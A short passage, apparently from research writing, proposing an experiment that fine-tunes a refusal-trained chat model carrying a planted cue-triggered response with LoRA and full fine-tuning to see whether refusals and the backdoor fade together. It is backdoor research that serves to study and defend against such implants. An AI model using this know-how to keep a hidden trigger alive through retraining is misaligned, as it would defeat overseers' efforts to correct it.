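A direct test would start with one chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests and has a planted response to a cue. Researchers would fine-tune it on harmless data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using several learning rates for each, and compare versions that had learned the new task equally well. If refusals and the planted response weakened together under both methods, the size of the change to the model would matter more than the choice of method. If LoRA preserved one and removed the other, that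 explanation would be wrong.
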